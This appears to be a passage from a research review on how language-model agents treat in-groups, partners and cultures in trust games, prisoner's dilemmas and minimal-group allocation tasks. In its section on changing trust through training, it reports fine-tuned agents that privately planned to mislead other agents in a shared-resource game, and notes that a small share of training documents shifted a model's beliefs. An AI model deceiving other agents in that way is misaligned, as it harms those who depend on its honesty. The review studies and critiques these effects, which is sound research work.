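Wang and colleagues' agents could favour their own group without giving up any of their own payoff. Chen points out in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) that the same is true of every published minimal-group allocation experiment with language models that Chen could find. These include the experiment in Lee's *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026), in which agents favoured their own arbitrary group in a single allocation.

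Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models on two tasks. Eight agents belonged to two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. In the first task, an agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group. In the second, it could also keep points for itself. Favouritism is the number of points given to the agent's own group member minus the number given to the other. The label effect is the favouritism that visible group labels add when the agents have no shared history. The history effect is the favouritism that ten earlier rounds of play add beyond the label effect.

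| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Chen concludes that the large label effect comes mostly from using a task in which giving is free, and that history is the main source of favouritism when agents give away points they could keep. However, part of this change may come from how favouritism is measured, because an agent that keeps points has fewer to hand out.

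Suppose an agent always gives insiders 90% of the points it gives away. In the free task it gives insiders 9 points and outsiders 1, so its favouritism, the difference between the two, is 8. If it keeps 7 points in the costly task, it gives 2.7 and 0.3, and its favouritism falls to 2.4. If ten rounds of mutual generosity then lead it to keep nothing, its favouritism returns to 8. By Chen's measures, the label effect would fall from 8 to 2.4 and the history effect would rise from 0 to 5.6, although the agent's preference between the groups never changed.

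This could easily have happened in the experiment. Agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points when they had no history, and nearly all the models kept 2.8 or fewer when they had one. GPT-5.6 Terra's figures are consistent with it keeping about 7.7 points when it had no history and, with or without a history, giving insiders almost all the points it gave away. The insider's share of the points given away would be a better measure of group preference.

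The wording of the free task mattered too. When Chen deleted the prompt's sentence about agents receiving nothing either way, the share of GPT-4.1 Mini's splits that were all-or-nothing fell from more than half to 25%, although the payoffs were the same.

### Following the group's example

Chen's evidence on history is stronger where it doesn't depend on how much agents keep. In another experiment, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with scripted ones. Depending on the script, agents saw each group favour itself, everyone split evenly, or their own group favour the outsiders. In another script, each group favoured itself, but the insider the agent had to judge had been stingy towards the agent, and the outsider had been generous.

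| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours outsiders | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All eighteen models favoured outsiders after seeing their own group do so. Keeping more or fewer points can change how strongly an agent favours one group but not which group it favours, so the models must have been responding to their group's behaviour. Most also favoured a generous outsider over a stingy insider, but the four smallest OpenAI models favoured the insider.

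A single score can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after playing real rounds. It had opened those games with even splits and so saw only an even history, which means the result doesn't establish a firm commitment to fairness. After a scripted history of favouritism, it showed a lot of favouritism itself. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied its group's generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied the group's favouritism.

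Chen also scripted a betrayal, in which two insiders persecuted the agent while the rest of its group went along. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models then gave much less to uninvolved insiders, usually keeping the points rather than giving them to outsiders. A public reprimand of the culprits by the rest of the group repaired more of the damage than an apology did. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal ended, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism was 9.3 after a reprimand, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 after neither. Chen argues that this is consistent with agents taking their cue from the group's behaviour.

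The results depend on the prompt. Rewriting it in plain prose reduced GPT-4.1 Mini's history effect from 3.8 to −0.1. Only the nine stronger OpenAI models showed a clear history effect under all four wordings Chen tried. Each figure comes from just four to eight simulated societies.

### Models that know the experiment

Minimal-group experiments are famous, so a model may have learned what result the experimenter expects. To test for this, Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied whether the prompt named the psychological experiment or presented it as a routine task, and whether the content was the textbook version or an invented equivalent. For minimal groups, the textbook version used admirers of Klee and Kandinsky, and the invented one used nonsense labels assigned by a coin flip.

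Naming an experiment in the prompt can change how a model behaves. In a classic conformity test, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B followed a group's obviously wrong answer 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when it didn't.

In the group experiment, the same model often refused to allocate points at all:

| Groups | Refusals, experiment not named | Refusals, experiment named |
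|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | 14.4% | 23.8% |
| Invented coin-flip groups | 19.4% | 10.0% |

Adding one sentence describing the model as either agreeable or sceptical brought refusals below 5% in every version. When the model allocated points in the named experiment, without the sceptical description, the insider's advantage was 22% to 25% of the pool for the painters' admirers and 13% to 15% for the invented groups. The smaller advantage for invented groups suggests that some of the effect depended on familiar content, although Bose tested only one example of each kind.

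Bose gives 35% as the human baseline, but the model's refusals make comparison difficult. Suppose the advantage is 22% among the 76% of replies that contain an allocation. If every refusal had been an even split, the overall advantage would be about 17%. If every refusal had given everything to the insider, it would be about 41%. The model could therefore be less or more biased than the human average.

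### Changing a model's trust through training

The studies so far described the partner's group only in the prompt. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) changed what a model had learned about a group before the game began. The researchers trained four copies of Qwen3-32B, each on about 12,400 invented news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and similar documents about people who use AI assistants.

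All four sets of documents used the same 1,625 scenarios, such as a researcher asking an assistant to survey a field, but differed in the users' predominant motive: helping others, exploiting others, legitimately advancing themselves, or simply completing the task. Kumar and colleagues had the first two versions, which they call prosocial and antisocial, play the sender in a trust game with $10. The prompt described the partner and listed ten of the partner's past exchanges with other players.

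| Partner | Past returns | Prosocial model sent | Antisocial model sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| AI-assistant user | Generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

In the device condition, a random device decided how much to return, but another participant still received the rest of the money. The antisocial model sent plenty in this condition, so it was still willing to part with money. Its distrust was directed at people, especially AI-assistant users, the group its training documents had disparaged. It sent an AI-assistant user only half as much as a person described in general terms, even when the user's record was as good as anyone else's.

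When asked separately how much an AI-assistant user would return if sent all $10, both models predicted about $15. If those predictions reflect the beliefs behind their choices, the antisocial model must have sent these users less for some reason other than expecting a poor return. It may have been less generous or disliked being cheated more. But the predictions may have had little to do with the choices.

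These results show that a model's trust is quite easy to change, but not always in the expected direction. Without any record of the partner's behaviour, both trained models sent more than the original Qwen3-32B, even though the antisocial one reported less trust in a questionnaire. After three exploitative exchanges, both sent nothing. After ten, the prosocial model sent $4.3, and it is hard to explain why more evidence of exploitation made it more trusting.

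Antisocial documents changed the model's stated beliefs about users even when they made up only 1% of the training text. This doesn't show that so few documents would change the amounts sent.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the study with OLMo 3.1, another open model. It sent an unfamiliar person $3.4 after prosocial training and $1.1 after antisocial training, compared with $2.3 before either. The prosocial version again sent more than the antisocial one, but this time antisocial training lowered trust below the original level. The antisocial version predicted it would get slightly more money back than the prosocial one did.

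The training affected more than trust. In a simulation where five agents shared a limited resource, one antisocial agent in each group caused all 15 groups to exhaust it. These agents had privately planned to mislead the others. With one prosocial agent in each group, 14 of the 15 groups survived. The documents described bad behaviour by users, but the model trained on them became less trustworthy. Its low transfers may reflect a broader change in character as well as distrust of users.

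Developers publish reports on how people use and misuse AI. Kumar and colleagues expect such reports to end up in later training data, where they could unintentionally change how the next version of a model treats people.

### Simulated Democrats and Republicans

A model can also imitate people who favour their own group. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) used base models to simulate supporters of the two main US parties. Base models have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to act as assistants. Each simulated person had a long life story, and the researchers matched these people to participants in earlier experiments by age, income and similar details. The prompt also stated the year of the original study.

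The table shows how much more senders in the trust game gave to supporters of their own party than to supporters of the other party. The human figures come from experiments by Carlin and Love (2018) and Whitt and colleagues (2021).

| Senders | Democrats, 2018 study | Republicans, 2018 study | Democrats, 2021 study | Republicans, 2021 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.65 | 1.22 | 2.11 | 1.76 |
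| Mistral Small | 0.83 | 1.37 | 1.49 | 2.00 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.65 | 1.04 | 2.15 | 1.31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.60 | 0.97 | 2.14 | 1.38 |

The models missed the human gap by an average of 0.21. The average error rose to 0.56 when a short list of demographic questions and answers replaced the life story in the prompt, though the life stories didn't help in every case. The models may have seen the human results in training.

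The human figures also differ considerably, with the gap among Democrats more than three times as large in one study as in the other. Whitt and colleagues had already found larger partisan gaps in dictator games than an earlier study had, and suggested that partisanship was growing. Moon and colleagues matched each simulation to a particular study, so they did not have to choose between the human figures.

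An assistant built on the same model might treat partners differently. Moon and colleagues argue that assistant training replaces many human voices with one helpful character. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Consistent with Moon and colleagues' argument, nearly all the base models clearly favoured the in-group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the models with further training did.

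### Is the bias human-like?

Apart from the partisan simulations, the evidence for a human-like bias is mostly that models and people show bias in the same direction. People often favour members of their own minimal group, and so do many models. Lee describes the human effect as replicated across cultures, but it could still be much stronger in some people than in others.

In Buchan and colleagues' 2002 experiment, a coloured label affected individualists but not collectivists, and in a later experiment Chinese students favoured outsiders. Almost any result from a model would therefore resemble some human sample. GPT-5.6 Terra resembles the individualists because it responds strongly to a label, and GPT-6 Astra resembles the collectivists because it ignores the label. A model that favoured outsiders could be compared with the Chinese students.

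A claim that a language model responds to a partner's group as people do means little unless it names a reference population and covers more than one condition. A model that resembled the 2002 collectivists should ignore a coloured label and rate members of the labelled group no more similar to itself than strangers. If it resembled the Chinese students studied by Song and colleagues, it should send more to a classmate. A model that ignored every kind of group would match neither pattern.

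Models and people must also be compared on similar tasks. In the classic minimal-group experiments, people divided rewards between two other people, so Chen's free task is the fairer comparison, even if it exaggerates how strongly models respond to a partner's group when they have something to lose. In Buchan and colleagues' study, senders gave up their own money, so the costly task is a better match for trust games.

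Chen looked for several other human patterns and found only some. Several models, most of them smaller, were more lenient towards a misbehaving member of their own group than towards an outsider who did the same, whereas people often judge the insider more harshly. Models also rarely accepted a free move to a richer group, contrary to social identity theory. No people played Chen's game, so these comparisons rely on published findings from other tasks.

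### Closeness or a familiar pattern?

When people favour their own group, they may feel closer to its members, as the students in Song and colleagues' study apparently did to their classmates. A group label might cause a comparable change in a model, or it might just lead the model to imitate the many stories in which people favour their own group.

Asking a model how close it feels to its partner won't settle whether it responds to the partner's group as people do, because its answer is also generated text. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) gave models a persona and asked them to estimate how strongly another person felt an emotion. The models gave higher estimates when that person shared the persona's race, nationality or religion. A model that has learned this pattern could convincingly report feeling closer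 to a partner from its own group even if nothing else about its response had changed.

Models' ratings can also differ from their choices. After Chen's agents changed groups, three models still said they preferred their old group in 79% to 89% of cases, while giving their points to strangers from the new one. This is some evidence against the idea that a single sense of closeness drives both, but it is not decisive, because the similarity ratings in the 2002 experiment did not explain people's transfers either.

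The model was not simply reciting the textbook result because, as Chen argues, it would then not have favoured outsiders after seeing its group do so. But the prompt included ten rounds in which Blue agents gave to Gold agents, and the model may have just continued that pattern, as language models are trained to do.

Group bias doesn't require language. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes artificial agents that learned only from images and rewards, yet came to favour partners of some colours. The bias grew out of familiarity, as the agents learned to associate certain colours with reward. Enough good experiences with the other colour removed it, though this took longer than learning the bias. Showing that a language model isn't copying human stories would therefore not establish closeness, because a learned association with reward could have the same effect.

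A better experiment would look inside the model as well as at its choices:

1. Researchers would first find a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes close from distant relationships, using text that mentions neither games nor group labels.
2. They would then check whether an invented label strengthens this pattern for a partner, without naming the experiment in the prompt.
3. Finally, they would suppress the pattern while leaving the label in place. As a control, they would make an equally large but random change to the model's activity.

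If the label's effect on transfers disappeared only when researchers suppressed the closeness pattern, the label would be working through the model's representation of closeness. If the effect survived, the label would probably be working in some other way, perhaps by prompting a familiar story. A positive result would not show that the model feels anything, and the representation might belong to a character the model is playing. The result would be more convincing if the pattern also changed behaviour that stories about group loyalty rarely describe, such as how carefully the model checks a partner's arithmetic.

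Kumar and colleagues have already used parts of this method. They identified an internal pattern for truth using statements about cities and translations, then used it to show that each trained model represented the claims about users in its own training documents as more true than the alternatives. When they altered patterns associated with emotions, most of the difference in trust between the prosocial and antisocial models remained, so the distrust they had trained into the model did not depend much on those patterns. They did not run the same test on a minimal-group label.

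## Can a prompt's language or an assigned nationality reproduce a population's behaviour?

There is little evidence so far that either can. Changing the language of a prompt often changes how much a model cooperates. But the direction of the change depends on the model and even on the size of the numbers in the prompt, and some of the translations were faulty. Telling a model that it belongs to a nation or tribe also changes its choices. Researchers have compared only some of those choices with those of real members, and the human results may have been in the models' training data.

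### One game in five languages

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had six commercial models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The prompt described an interrogation in which each player should keep its own penalty low. Each player receives 6 penalty points if both choose Option A and 2 if both choose Option B. If they choose differently, the player who chose A receives none and the other receives 10. Choosing A saves a player 2 or 4 points whatever the partner does, so A is defection and B is cooperation.

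The researchers also multiplied all the penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard game theory, this doesn't change how players should choose. With a factor of 10, for example, choosing A saves a player 20 or 40 points, and both players still do better if both choose B. People sometimes behave differently when a lot of real money is at stake, but these penalties had no consequences for anyone.

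Each prompt also told the player that it was either cooperative or selfish. Ten repetitions of every combination made 12,000 games.

Every model's cooperation rate changed with the factor. Grok 4.20's varied most, from 27% at a factor of 0.01 to 91% at a factor of 2, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's varied least, from 58% to 65%. Chance doesn't explain this, because Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's highest and lowest rates were 19 points apart, but repeating four of its conditions changed the rates by at most 4 points. The number of decimals doesn't explain it either, at least in that model, because writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation rate by only about 1 point.

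Averaging the published rates over the ten factors gives a comparison of the languages:

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 43% | 24% | 57% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 66% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% | 62% | 54% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 73% | 76% | 71% | 84% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 37% | 47% | 46% | 42% |
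| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 80% | 84% | 60% | 59% |

Arabic prompts produced the least cooperation in GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 but the most in both Gemini models. Vietnamese prompts produced the least in Claude and the most in Grok. Across the five models in their main results, Han and colleagues found that language alone explained 1.5% of the variation between conditions, while the particular combination of model and language explained 17%. If all the models had absorbed the same cultural patterns from each language, language alone should have explained much more.

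Which language produces more cooperation can also depend on the size of the penalties. At a factor of 0.01, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 75% of decisions in French and 45% in English. At a factor of 1, it cooperated in 55% in French and 86% in English. It is hard to think of a difference between French-speaking and English-speaking societies that would reverse when a penalty changes from 0.02 to 2.

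### A fault in the translations

The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed the numbers as penalties but told the model to maximise its reward, which makes their scores especially hard to interpret. Han and colleagues took the prompts from FAIRGAME, an existing program for running games with language models, and kept this fault so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. They reject a cultural explanation of the differences between languages because of the fault.

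This fault could reverse the meaning of a model's choice as well as confuse the model, because the same numbers, treated as rewards, form a prisoner's dilemma with the two options swapped. B earns a player 10 points instead of 6 if the other player chooses A, and 2 instead of 0 if the other chooses B, so B is the selfish choice. If both choose A, each gets 6, compared with 2 if both choose B, so A is the cooperative choice. A model cooperating under the instruction to maximise its reward would therefore choose A, and the researchers would count it as defecting. The scores don't show how often this happened.

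Comparisons within one language are safer because the wording stayed the same at every factor. But the fault could still change how a model reacts to large and small numbers.

### The case for a cultural explanation

An earlier study by much the same team interpreted differences between languages as cultural. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, looked for four strategies in games played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B:

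- always cooperate
- always defect
- tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move
- win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a choice that went well and changes one that went badly

The researchers trained a classifier on artificial examples of these strategies and kept only the games it classified with more than 90% confidence. Arabic prompts produced the most unconditional defection, followed by Vietnamese, while French prompts produced the most cooperative play. The order of the languages was similar across the four models. They call this "Linguistic-Cultural Priming" and suggest that a prompt's language brings out cultural patterns in the training data.

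The idea is reasonable, because much of the text in a language comes from native speakers, and a model could learn their habits along with their grammar. Four models from different companies also showed a similar order, as one would expect if they had learned from similar text.

But the paper's appendix reports nearly the opposite result, with English prompts producing the most unconditional defection and Vietnamese prompts the most unconditional cooperation. Huynh and colleagues attribute the defection to individualistic ideas in English text and the cooperation to collectivist norms in Vietnamese. The paper thus offers cultural explanations for two results that can't both be right, which suggests that such explanations are too easy to find.

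Their public goods game doesn't resolve the contradiction. Vietnamese prompts generally produced less cooperation than English ones, by up to 29 percentage points when the model played a cooperative character. In that condition, however, Mistral Large cooperated about equally in both languages.

The strategy labels are also uncertain, because ten rounds are often too few to tell strategies apart. A player who cooperates in every round with a cooperative partner could be following any of the four strategies except unconditional defection. The stable order of languages did not reappear in Han and colleagues' later, larger experiment, although they used newer models and measured cooperation rates as well as strategies.

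Faulty translation is a serious alternative explanation. The 2025 study also used FAIRGAME, so its Arabic and Chinese prompts probably had the fault described above, which could have made cooperative play look like defection in Arabic. The fault is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the Chinese prompts produced relatively little unconditional defection. It still could if the models resolved the conflicting instructions differently in the two languages.

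Models also learn from much more English text than Vietnamese, so they may understand the same rules less well in Vietnamese. Huynh and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them when the prompts were in Vietnamese and the penalties were a tenth of the usual size. That looks like a misunderstanding of the game, but it might have been mistaken for a cultural difference if it had happened a little less often.

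Huynh and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had run the same games with people under matched conditions, so there is no human result to compare with the models' scores. Language is a poor substitute for a population, since people in more than twenty countries speak Arabic. Average cooperation varies little between societies once researchers allow for differences in study design, so GPT-5.4 Nano's 34-point gap between English and Arabic would be surprisingly large if it reflected a real human difference.

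Culture may still have some influence, but the simplest explanations for most of these results are the wording and the model's grasp of the language, and the experiments can't rule out either.

### Separating language from culture

A control experiment would keep the model, the payoffs, the order of the options and the meaning of the instructions the same in every language. A single translation per language isn't enough to ensure that the meaning stays the same, so researchers could commission several independent translations and have other translators translate each one back into English. If results differed as much between two Vietnamese versions as between the Vietnamese and English versions, wording would explain the difference between the languages at least as well as language itself.

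Researchers should also check that the model interprets the task correctly in each language. Before the game, they could give it simple choices with no partner, such as a penalty of 2 or a penalty of 6, and ask what each player would receive after a given pair of moves. They could exclude any language in which the model often answered wrongly. To examine the effect of unequal training text, they could compare languages whose speakers live side by side, such as Spanish and Catalan. A large difference between the two would more likely come from the amount of text than from culture.

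Nationality has to vary separately from language. Suppose a model cooperated at these invented rates:

| | Prompt describes an American | Prompt describes a Vietnamese person |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 60% | 50% |
| Vietnamese prompt | 45% | 35% |

Prompting in Vietnamese lowers cooperation by 15 points for either nationality, and assigning Vietnamese nationality lowers it by 10 points in either language. Researchers who compared only an American persona prompted in English with a Vietnamese persona prompted in Vietnamese would find a 25-point gap and might attribute all of it to culture.

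Finally, people should play with the same instructions. Bilingual participants would be especially useful, because researchers could assign them to a language at random. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, cite research in which an interview's language affected the political opinions people reported. A language effect in a model could therefore resemble a real human one, but it would then reflect how language affects one person rather than how populations differ.

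### When a persona has the opposite effect

Researchers can avoid translation by writing every prompt in English and assigning the model a nationality or background. This assumes the model interprets the persona as intended, which isn't guaranteed even for very simple personas.

In the games run by Han and colleagues, Qwen3 235B cooperated 7% of the time when the prompt said "You are cooperative" and 80% of the time when it said "You are selfish". Grok 4.20 also cooperated more as a selfish character, at every payoff factor. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only at the two smallest factors, where the penalties were very small. Its selfish character cooperated 22 percentage points more than its cooperative one at those factors, and 21 points less at the larger ones.

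The interrogation story may have caused some of this, because a suspect can cooperate with either a partner in crime or the police. Han and colleagues think Qwen and Grok may have chosen the police. But the story was the same at every factor, so it alone doesn't explain why Claude's response reversed. If the word "cooperative" can have the opposite of its intended effect, researchers should check whether "Vietnamese" or "Hadza" work as intended.

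### Agents for six small-scale societies

González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, in *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, used much longer personas. They built "synthetic cultural agents" for six small-scale societies, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania and Machiguenga farmers in the Peruvian Amazon. They searched the web for material on each society, selected the most relevant passages and had a language model turn them into a profile of the society's economy, kinship, politics and values. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, then played as a representative member of each society.

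The agents played the dictator game and the ultimatum game. They also did a test of the endowment effect, the tendency to value things more once one owns them. None of them played the trust game. The researchers looked for human results with which to compare each agent:

| Society | Human dictator game | Human ultimatum game | Human endowment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tsimané | Yes | Yes | None found |
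| Orma | Yes | Yes | None found |
| Machiguenga | None found | Yes | None found |
| Aché | None found | Yes | None found |
| Yanomami | None found | None found | None found |

The profiles affected the agents' choices. In the dictator game, the Machiguenga agent was willing to give nothing in 20 of 100 replies, compared with 3 for the Aché agent and none for GPT-3.5 without a profile. This seems to fit descriptions of the two societies, since the Machiguenga cooperate mainly within the family and the Aché share meat among all households. But the researchers found no human dictator games for either society, so they could not check whether real people in the two societies differ in this way.

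The match is less impressive where human results exist. In the ultimatum game, most agents favoured offering 60% of the money, more than people in the studied societies usually offered. GPT-3.5 without a profile also favoured 60%. The Machiguenga agent was generous, although human Machiguenga proposers made low offers. Only the Yanomami agent behaved much like a self-interested player, and there is no human experiment with the Yanomami for comparison.

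González Bonorino and colleagues conclude that their agents qualitatively resemble the real populations. That seems too favourable for the ultimatum offers, since much of the agents' generosity probably came from GPT-3.5 itself. The researchers present the method as a way to prepare experiments with people, not to replace them, and preparation doesn't require high accuracy.

The way the agents made their choices also complicates the comparison. GPT-3.5 answered yes or no 100 times to each possible offer, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, so it could accept several offers or none instead of choosing one. As dictator, the Yanomami agent said yes only 4 times in 1,100. A human dictator has to choose a division, even if that means keeping all the money, and so couldn't refuse every offer as an agent could.

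The agents also leave out differences within a society. González Bonorino and colleagues used one representative agent per society and didn't try to model how its members vary. Among the real Tsimané, offers in the dictator game varied considerably from village to village, and a hundred replies to the same profile can't reproduce that variation.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

The Hadza agent shows why knowing about a culture differs from behaving like its members. The Hadza have a strong ethic of sharing, and the agent made generous offers in the ultimatum game. But when Hadza people played the dictator game, their most common offer was between nothing and 10%.

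A possible explanation is that Hadza people share partly because others expect it and feel entitled to a portion, which González Bonorino and colleagues describe as "tolerated theft". Someone who lives with such demands may welcome a chance to keep something when the partner is anonymous. The norm of sharing and the low offer would then both be typical of the Hadza.

A model whose training data describes only the norm could answer questions about Hadza customs correctly and still make the wrong offer, because the right offer also depends on when the norm applies and what people do when it doesn't. Quizzing a model on a country's customs is therefore not a good substitute for comparing its choices with those of people who live there.

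### Profiles from the World Values Survey

Guan and colleagues based their simulated people on 96,125 real responses to the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their lives and opinions. They turned each response into a short description that begins with "You are" and gives details such as country, age, education, income, religion and social class. Language models then played the standard trust game as these people, with an anonymous partner.

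In both models compared, simulated senders passed on more money if they had more education or belonged to a higher social class. The amounts differed between the models even though the profiles came from the same survey, so at most one model's average can be correct, and both may be wrong.

The researchers take the similar trends as evidence that the simulation captures robust social patterns. But two models can show the same trends because they learned the same generalisation about educated people, whether or not it holds in every country. The human comparison they report is for a different game, the ultimatum game, where the average simulated offer was 41 out of 100 and people in experiments commonly offer 40 to 50. This supports the simulation's general level of generosity, but it doesn't test whether simulated Egyptians, for example, behave like Egyptians.

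The system can simulate a billion agents in other tasks. In the trust game, Guan and colleagues found that the difference between young and old senders became clearer as they added more agents. Adding agents reduces random error but not a bias in the model. Suppose the agents send $1.50 too much on average and their choices have a standard deviation of $2. The random error in the average is about 2/√100, or $0.20, with 100 agents and $0.002 with a million. The average looks much more precise with a million agents, but it is still $1.50 too high.

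Guan and colleagues recommend treating such results as hypotheses to test with people. They also advise researchers to compare several models and languages, because the language agents communicated in also affected the results of their simulation of changing opinions. Agents changed their minds about short videos more often in Chinese than in French (30% against 25%), but slightly less often about whether the Earth is flat (45% against 47%).

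### Results the model may have read

González Bonorino and colleagues concede that their model's training text may have included accounts of the human experiments. The experiments with the Hadza, the Machiguenga and similar societies are well known in economics and anthropology. Ludwig and colleagues propose that the human data used to check a model must not appear in its training text, and these results don't meet that standard.

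The web search could also reveal the answer. For the Hadza, it returned a Wikipedia article, an encyclopedia entry and several popular articles, any of which could mention how Hadza people share or play such games. Even a profile without experimental results can reveal much of the answer. For example, researchers have attributed the Machiguenga's low offers to the fact that they cooperate mainly within the family, so a profile that includes this fact already contains the explanation.

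Guan and colleagues didn't retrieve documents about each country for their trust game, so the main risk there is what the model learned in training. Gemini 2.0 Flash played most of the games, and its training data could have contained research on how trust varies with education and class, including research based on the same survey. The model could reproduce an upward trend without having memorised any particular number.

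A model can imitate people poorly even if its training data included the experimental results. Results from human ultimatum games were available long before GPT-3.5, but the synthetic agents still offered more than people did. A poor match is therefore stronger evidence against a simulation than a good match is for it.

Researchers could test whether an agent is relying on memory by swapping the names on two societies' profiles. If an agent with the Aché profile and the name "Machiguenga" behaved like the real Machiguenga, it would probably be recalling what it had read about them. If it behaved like the real Aché, the profile would be influencing its behaviour more than the name. Researchers could also remove every document that mentions an experiment before writing the profiles.

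New human data would be more convincing, because the model can't have memorised the results of experiments that nobody has run. Researchers could fill in the missing entries in the table above by publishing the agents' predictions for the Machiguenga and Aché in the dictator game, or for the Yanomami in either game, and then running the experiments with people.

### From an average to a response to social distance

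A model could match a population's average exactly and still respond to social distance differently from that population, because very different ways of treating friends and strangers can produce the same average. Similarly, a model that sends strangers the same amount as people do may still send close partners a different amount.

A model might still get both right, since descriptions of a society often include how people treat relatives and outsiders. The Machiguenga profile could, in principle, lead an agent to be generous with relatives and cautious with outsiders. But a model's behaviour in one condition doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another. GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, cooperated more in English than in French at ordinary payoffs, but not at tiny ones.

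Neither of the two population simulations tested how agents treat partners from another society. The synthetic agents always played with an unnamed member of their own society, and the agents based on the World Values Survey always played the trust game with an anonymous partner. Moon and colleagues came closer by simulating Democrats and Republicans, although their simulation was less accurate on average without long life stories. Both parties also belong to one country, and partisanship is only one kind of social distance.

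A prompt that states only a nationality would probably do worse. A model told that it is a Chinese student might favour classmates, as the students in Song and colleagues' experiment did. If it did so because it had learned that Chinese people favour insiders, it might also favour members of a group formed ten minutes earlier. The Chinese students in the 2006 experiment instead sent more to outsiders. A good simulation would have to reproduce both results and, since both are published, also predict a new one.

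An easier first test could use the World Values Survey, which asks people how much they trust their family, their neighbours, people they meet for the first time and people of another nationality. Researchers could give a model each respondent's background without these answers, ask it the same questions and check whether the gap between trust in family and trust in strangers matches the survey's in each country. A close match would be only weak evidence, because the survey answers are public and stated trust may differ from the money people send in a trust game. But a model that got the gaps wrong would be a poor choice for simulating how people in those countries treat different partners.

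## Do people in different countries cooperate with AI agents in the same way?

People in Japan and the United States treat AI agents differently in at least one kind of game, but few experiments compare countries directly. In the clearest case, most American participants took advantage of an AI agent that had just trusted them, although most repaid a person who had done the same. Japanese participants treated the two more alike. The countries differed much less in how readily people trusted an AI agent. These results don't measure how trustworthy the agent is, because people react partly to what they already think of machines.

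### A trust game with a person or a machine

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares 600 people recruited in Japan with 604 people from the researchers' earlier study in the United States. Each participant played one game, once, for real money. The researchers told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI agent.

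About two thirds of each sample played a trust game with two options per player. The first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses whether they each get 70 points or she gets 100 and the first player gets nothing. The rest of the sample played a prisoner's dilemma.

| Choice | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI agent | US, human partner | US, AI agent |
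|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player trusts | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Second player cooperates after being trusted | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Player cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

In both countries, first players trusted AI agents at least as often as they trusted people. But second players in the United States were less than half as likely to cooperate with an AI agent as with a person (P < .001). In Japan, the difference among second players was ten percentage points and could be due to chance (P = .11). Karpus and colleagues call the American pattern algorithm exploitation, a greater willingness to take advantage of a cooperative machine than of a cooperative person.

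Low expectations can't explain why American second players cooperated with AI agents less often than Japanese second players did, because a second player chooses knowing that the first player has already trusted her. Most of the American second players (83%) had also expected the AI agent to cooperate. Fewer of the Japanese second players expected this of AI agents (70%) than of people (82%).

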